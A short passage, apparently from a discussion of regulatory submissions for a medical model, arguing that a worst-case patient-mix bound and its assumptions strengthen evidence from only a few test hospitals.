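But the bound could still strengthen a submission. The manufacturer has to explain why its data are representative, and the worst-case patient mix shows which differences would matter most. In the example, at least one test site should have many group B patients. The bound could also support a warning in the labelling about hospitals where that group is unusually common.

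Three test sites still leave a lot of uncertainty about the next hospital. Even if the model met its limit at three sites drawn at random, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of hospitals where it would fail is 63%. A manufacturer that wants to sell the device widely therefore has reason to report a bound and its assumptions alongside the site results.
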